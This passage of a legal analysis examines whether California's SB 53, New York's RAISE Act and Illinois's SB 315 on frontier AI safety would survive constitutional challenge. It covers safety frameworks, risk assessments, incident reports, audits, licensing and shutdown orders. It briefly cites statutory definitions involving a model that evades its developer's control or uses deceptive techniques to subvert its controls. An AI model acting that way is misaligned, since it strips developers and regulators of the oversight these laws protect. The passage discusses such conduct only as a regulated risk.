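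A developer may also have good commercial reasons not to sue the government. Even during the litigation, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on the company's new Mythos model. A company that wants federal contracts, or permission to sell its models abroad, may accept an order that it could have challenged. Courts would then have few chances to decide how much power the government has over AI developers.

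## How frontier AI safety rules would fare

Three states have passed safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over any of them, so predictions about whether courts would uphold them depend on rulings about other laws.

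All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Akerman estimates that perhaps a dozen companies qualify. The laws are mainly concerned with "catastrophic risk," which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two results in a single incident: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

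- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

### Why nobody has sued

Some of the companies best placed to sue support these laws. Akerman reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315. OpenAI's chief of global affairs said the company's policy was now to get a series of similar state laws passed. The laws also require little that is new. Legislators in California and New York wrote in their statutes that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million.

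The trade groups CCIA, TechNet and Chamber of Progress criticized the Illinois bill, mostly on practical grounds. Chamber of Progress called it "all liability and no standards." CCIA often sues states and could still sue over this bill. xAI is also a plausible plaintiff, having sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over other AI laws.

A company that sued now would have trouble showing irreparable harm because it would have to explain why it waited eleven months to challenge SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final RAISE Act on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so a December suit would be late there too. The Second and Seventh Circuits, which cover New York and Illinois, do not treat ordinary compliance costs as irreparable harm, so a challenger in either state would depend heavily on its speech claim. A challenger could at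 least show a threat of enforcement in New York, where the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Most lawyers who have written about these laws expect them to survive. Akerman thinks SB 315 is "on solid footing" against claims of compelled speech, vagueness and excessive burden on interstate commerce. Sokhansanj and Arnold call AI transparency laws viable but warn that the case law is becoming less predictable. The main dissent comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published Perault and Ramaswamy's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025). The paper argued that proposals then pending in California and New York risked imposing costs on other states that far outweighed their local benefits.

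Civil-liberties groups have focused on AI laws other than safety rules. FIRE (2026) objects that bills requiring developers or users to attach disclaimers to AI-generated expression would make them "government mouthpieces." A safety plan differs from these disclaimers because it describes the company and does not interrupt the model's output. EPIC joined the brief defending California's training-data law in *xAI v. Bonta*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI in that appeal could endanger all three safety laws, although an advocate it interviewed thought xAI's chances were "probably pretty low."

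### What a lawsuit could do to each duty

In this table's last column, "rulings" means courts have decided cases about a similar duty, and "inference" means the entry extends a principle from a less similar case.

| Duty | Speech or conduct | Probable test | What a suit could do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Compelled speech, mostly factual | *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* | Delay it at most | Rulings |
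| Publish risk assessments | Compelled speech, partly judgment | *Central Hudson* or strict scrutiny | Delay it, perhaps void it | Rulings, which conflict |
| Make no misleading statements about risk | Speech | None for misleading ads, strict scrutiny for political argument | Void some applications | Rulings on ads, otherwise inference |
| Report incidents to an agency | Compelled speech, mostly factual | Intermediate scrutiny or weaker | Neither | Inference |
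| Undergo an independent audit | Conduct, plus publication of the report | Rational basis for the audit, *Central Hudson* for publication | Delay publication | Inference |
| Protect whistleblowers | Conduct | Rational basis | Neither | Inference |
| File company details before operating | Mostly conduct | Rational basis or intermediate | Neither | Inference |
| Test a model before release | Mostly conduct | Rational basis or intermediate | Delay it | Inference |
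| Get a license before release | Depends on the grounds for refusal | Intermediate scrutiny or the rules on prior restraint | Delay it, or void a badly worded law | Rulings on permits, inference for AI |
| Do not publish model weights | Disputed | Intermediate scrutiny | Delay it, perhaps void a broad ban | Rulings on code, inference for weights |
| Shut a model down | Conduct, if the reason is what the model did | Rational basis or intermediate | Delay a particular order | Inference |
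| Do not build superintelligence | Mostly conduct | Rational basis or intermediate | Delay it, perhaps void it as vague | Inference |

### Safety plans and risk assessments

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside evaluators. This is compelled speech, but the company describes its own practices in its own words. The courts that allowed California to collect training-data summaries and basic emissions figures would probably allow this requirement too.

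The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects. That phrase makes the law a little harder to defend, because under *Central Hudson* the state must justify how much it requires. A new state office can also add reporting and publication requirements, and a developer could challenge each one when the office adopts it.

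Developers have a stronger case against the requirement to publish a report with each new model. The report includes summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. These assessments take judgment, such as predicting whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Ninth Circuit has rejected laws that forced companies to judge risks to children and financial risks from climate change. A developer could also argue that a model would help with weapons largely by telling people things, so the state is making the developer evaluate speech.

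The states can answer that SB 53 lets the company set its own risk thresholds and conclude that the danger is small. California's children's code made companies judge content, much of it other people's, and plan to reduce children's exposure to it. SB 53 concerns the developer's own product and excludes information already public in a similar form. Akerman adds that nobody seems to dispute the value of a policy against catastrophic risks. People do dispute how likely those catastrophes are, and scientific disagreement was enough to defeat the cancer warnings for glyphosate. But those warnings made sellers suggest that their product was dangerous, whereas a developer may publish an assessment that its product is not dangerous. The requirement will probably survive, but of the disclosure duties, it is the one a court is most likely to block.

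A developer's duty to comply with its own framework is easier to defend because it resembles holding a company to an advertised promise. The developer can reduce its exposure by promising less. SB 53 lets it weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

All three laws also forbid developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertisements, but the ban could also reach a newspaper article in which a chief executive opposes a safety bill and writes that the company's models could never help anyone build a weapon. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court held 4–3 that Nike's public defense of conditions in its suppliers' factories was commercial speech. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question.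 A facial challenge to the AI laws would probably fail because they exempt statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, but a developer fined for a political argument would have a much better as-applied claim.

### Incident reports, audits and whistleblowers

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state agency, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Most of the incidents they must report are events such as a death that follows the theft of model weights. The reports are exempt from public records laws. Employers already have to tell federal regulators about a workplace death within eight hours, and a court ruling that struck down the AI reporting requirements would put rules like that one in doubt.

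One type of incident requires more judgment. A developer must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert its controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk." A company might dispute that its model deceived anyone, and the Ninth Circuit has held that the First Amendment applies even to confidential reports. But a First Amendment objection on this point is a better defense against a particular fine than a reason to block the whole reporting system.

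Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. California dropped a plan for audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor each year from 2028 and give it access to unredacted documents. These duties regulate conduct. The First Amendment problem arises because the developer must also post a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report on its own website, including any material failures to comply.

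A developer could cite *Pacific Gas & Electric*, which let a utility keep a consumer group's material out of its billing envelopes, against Illinois's audit requirement. Illinois has the better argument, because public companies already publish auditors' opinions on their accounts, and the developer chooses the auditor, who must report on compliance, not politics. Vagueness is a more serious problem, because the audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards," and Akerman notes that AI safety auditing has no broadly recognized certification standards. If none exist by 2028, a developer could plausibly say that it cannot tell what a valid audit is, though a judge might consider that claim premature in early 2027.

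California and Illinois bar developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, or using contracts to silence them. New York's final law has no such section. These rules regulate how an employer treats its staff, so courts would probably apply rational basis review. A developer's best objection is that employees could reveal trade secrets, but the laws protect only disclosures to government authorities and certain people inside the company.

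Employers must also notify staff of these rights. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit rejected a federal rule requiring employers to post a notice about union rights. The court relied partly on compelled-speech cases, but it overruled some of that reasoning in its meat-label decision a year later. Even if a court struck down the notice requirement, the ban on retaliation would remain.

### Conditions on releasing a model

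New York's law has one provision that looks like a license. From January 1, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the new office's costs. Illinois has a similar rule. New York's statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office has no express power to reject a model because it is dangerous. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day.

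Developers could argue that New York's fee violates the First Amendment. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers. New York's fee also falls on only a few companies, and they may claim to be speakers. But in *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), the Court held that a state may charge parade organizers for the cost of administering permits, and New York's fee likewise covers administrative costs. The filing rule should survive unless the office starts using it to demand much more than contact details.

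A rule requiring developers to test whether a model can break into computer networks would also mostly regulate conduct, as a crash-test rule for cars does. In its Colorado suit, xAI called developing a model an "expressive act," according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. If a court accepted that description for every engineering decision, nearly any AI safety rule would face heightened scrutiny. xAI's argument is stronger against a rule requiring tests for biased or offensive answers, because the state would then be choosing which ideas count as defects.

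Whether a rule on model weights survives depends partly on the state's purpose. Requiring developers to protect weights from thieves burdens no one who wants to speak, but a ban on publishing weights burdens the speech of researchers, at least. The cases on computer code suggest that such a ban would face intermediate scrutiny. The state's strongest argument is that nobody can recall weights once people have copied them, and that users can remove a model's safeguards. The developer would reply that a ban on all weights above a size limit covers many harmless models.

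The government has occasionally persuaded a court to forbid publication of dangerous technical information. In 1979 a federal judge ordered *The Progressive* magazine not to print an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. A state that tries to restrict the publication of model weights could have the same problem if an equally capable model is available from abroad. If it relied on national security, the federal government could expect more deference, as it received in *TikTok v. Garland*.

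### Shutdown orders and a ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Governor Hochul said New York could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The idea follows California's lead, according to Edwards (2026, *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*). A law requiring developers to be able to turn off their models would be fairly safe from constitutional challenge because it would regulate design. An order to turn off a model is riskier because it could shut down a service that millions of people use to read and write.

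Two Supreme Court cases mark the limits of shutdown orders. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court struck down an order that had shut a newspaper as a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" nuisance. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let New York officials seek to close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. Closing the store would stop it from selling books there, but the reason had nothing to do with the books. A state can rely on *Arcara* if it shuts down a model for attacking computer networks, but *Near* will be an obstacle if its reason is that the model spreads conspiracy theories.

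The developer would also claim a right to a hearing. The Court held in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) that officials may immediately close a dangerous mine if the owner gets a prompt hearing afterward. A shutdown law modeled on that rule would probably satisfy due process. A judge could still suspend a particular order within days if the evidence of danger was weak.

A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would prohibit building the technology regardless of what it would output. The government would argue that it may ban an extremely dangerous technology even if scientists could learn from it. Developers would argue that a total ban prevents an enormous amount of lawful expression and research. They might persuade a court to apply intermediate scrutiny, but a ban could survive that test if the government has good evidence of the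 danger.

The definition is the weakest part of a ban on superintelligent AI. A developer has to know before it trains a model whether the result will be illegal, and nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities. A law banning AI "smarter than humans" would invite a vagueness challenge. A limit on training compute would be clear, but it would also ban some models that are not superintelligent. Developers could also escape a state ban by moving elsewhere, and if the state tried to stop them there, it would be regulating activity outside its borders.

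### A licensing law from enactment to appeal

None of the three states requires approval before a developer releases a model. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it, would have forbidden a release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that rule. Suppose another state goes further and requires developers to get approval from a new AI safety office before releasing any model trained with more than 10^27 operations. The governor signs the law in May, it takes effect on January 1, and a developer plans to release a chatbot in February.

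The developer should sue by June to avoid an argument that it waited too long. It would name the head of the office and the attorney general as defendants, and it might add a researcher who wants to use the chatbot as a co-plaintiff. It should sue in its own name because, after *Moody*, the judge will want facts about its product, and after *CASA*, an injunction won by someone else may not protect it.

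The state will argue that the developer must apply for approval before suing. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a city's permit rules for newspaper boxes without applying, because the mayor had almost unlimited discretion to refuse. But that holding applies only to permits closely connected with expression, which the Court contrasted with building permits. A law covering every large model, including those that design proteins or control robots, looks more like a building code than a law covering only chatbots does.

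That breadth also makes a facial challenge harder, since the judge must weigh the law's effect on chatbots against its effect on the other models. The developer would therefore challenge the law as applied to its chatbot, and bring a facial challenge only on the ground that the law gives officials too much discretion, because that defect affects every application.

The judge might assume that the law burdens some speech, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*. From there the result depends mainly on the wording:

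| Part of the law | Wording that helps the state | Wording that helps the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for refusal | The model can carry out a cyberattack without human help | The model may give "harmful or misleading" answers |
| Discretion | The office "shall" approve a model that passes listed tests | The office "may" approve a model "in the public interest" |
| Deadline | Approval is automatic after 30 days | None |
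| Court review | A judge reviews any refusal promptly | The developer can appeal only within the agency |
| Reach | Release to users in the state | Release anywhere by a company that does business in the state |

The wording that favors the developer makes the law similar to the film censorship that the Supreme Court rejected in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a ban and bear the burden of proof there. The judge would probably grant a preliminary injunction before January 1.

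*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) is the better precedent under the wording that favors the state. Chicago required permits for park events with more than 50 people, and advocates of legal marijuana challenged the rule. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously because officials had to follow clear standards unrelated to an event's message, and applicants could go to court. A judge who followed *Thomas* would probably apply intermediate scrutiny and refuse the injunction.

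The outcome is hardest to predict for a rule that would refuse approval to a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons. Because the refusal would depend on what the model tells people, a court might apply strict scrutiny. The state's interest is clearly compelling, and it could improve its chances by exempting information that is already public, as SB 53 does. It would still have to show that a less restrictive rule, such as liability after release, would not work, which is a reasonable argument when the weapon could kill thousands of people.

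Even a developer with a strong speech claim could lose on the balance of harms, as the environmental groups did in *Winter*. The state would argue that a released model could cause a disaster before trial. That argument is most convincing if the developer plans to publish the weights. It is weaker if the developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two models in June.

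Whoever loses would appeal and might ask for an emergency order in the meantime. A delay as long as some in the suits over minors' social media accounts could last for most of a frontier model's commercial life, so a developer might get what it wants even if an appeals court later overturns the injunction. If the judge denies the injunction, the company would have to apply for approval or keep the model out of the state. Approval could end the dispute over that model, although the company could try to continue the case for its next one.

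On appeal, the state with the narrow law would probably win. The state with the broad law would probably lose unless the court could sever the unconstitutional words. The appeals court would also consider the dormant Commerce Clause. A law that controls releases nationwide would support Perault and Ramaswamy's argument much better than SB 53 does, and it would be an obvious target for the Justice Department's AI task force.

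### Drafting choices and their costs

A badly designed state law can hurt other states too, because, as Sokhansanj and Arnold warn, it can create a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend. But most choices that make a law safer in court also make it less useful.

The easiest improvement is to require facts rather than opinions. A state could require a developer to publish which tests it ran and the scores, without making it declare the model safe or dangerous. But most readers can't learn much from a score without an explanation, and a developer that doesn't have to give an overall judgment can choose tests its model will pass. The public also wouldn't learn the company's own view of the danger, which may be the most valuable information the company has.

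Confidential reports to an agency protect trade secrets and avoid making a company criticize itself in public. They also weaken one of the state's best arguments, which is that disclosure helps customers. California defends its training-data law by saying that customers use the summaries to choose between products, but customers cannot use a confidential report that way. The state would have to justify such a report by the agency's need to prevent accidents. Confidentiality also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when the agency does nothing, a problem SB 53 partly addresses by requiring annual public reports with anonymized information about incidents.

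Duties tied to a model's capabilities are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than duties tied to its content. Courts will probably apply a more lenient test to a rule about whether a model can break into a power plant's computers than to one about what it may say. But some dangerous capabilities, such as explaining how to make a virus more contagious, consist of giving answers, so a rule that avoids content altogether would miss them.

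Legislatures use training compute as a crude substitute for capability because it is easy to measure. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and a challenger could quote that finding to argue that the law leaves out part of the problem. That omission would matter more under strict scrutiny than under intermediate scrutiny. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, which should help the threshold match the models that pose the risk, though frequent changes would make it harder for developers to plan.

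Severability means that the rest of a law stays in force when a court strikes down part of it. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, has a severability clause that preserves the law's other "provisions" and its other "applications." If a court held that California could not punish a chief executive's newspaper article, the state could still punish a misleading advertisement under the same sentence of the law. New York's clause, in the State Senate's text of the law, protects each remaining "clause, sentence, paragraph, subdivision, section or part" but does not mention applications. A New York court could still limit the law to its valid uses, but the state would have less statutory text to support that reading.

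A severability clause helps only if the rest of the law works by itself. In SB 53, the whistleblower rules and incident reports could easily survive without the public risk assessments. Illinois's audits depend more on its framework requirement, because without a framework an auditor would have little to check. Severability may also leave a state with a law its legislators would not have chosen. For example, if a court struck down a licensing law's grounds for refusal, every developer would still have to apply, but the licensing office could no longer stop a dangerous model.
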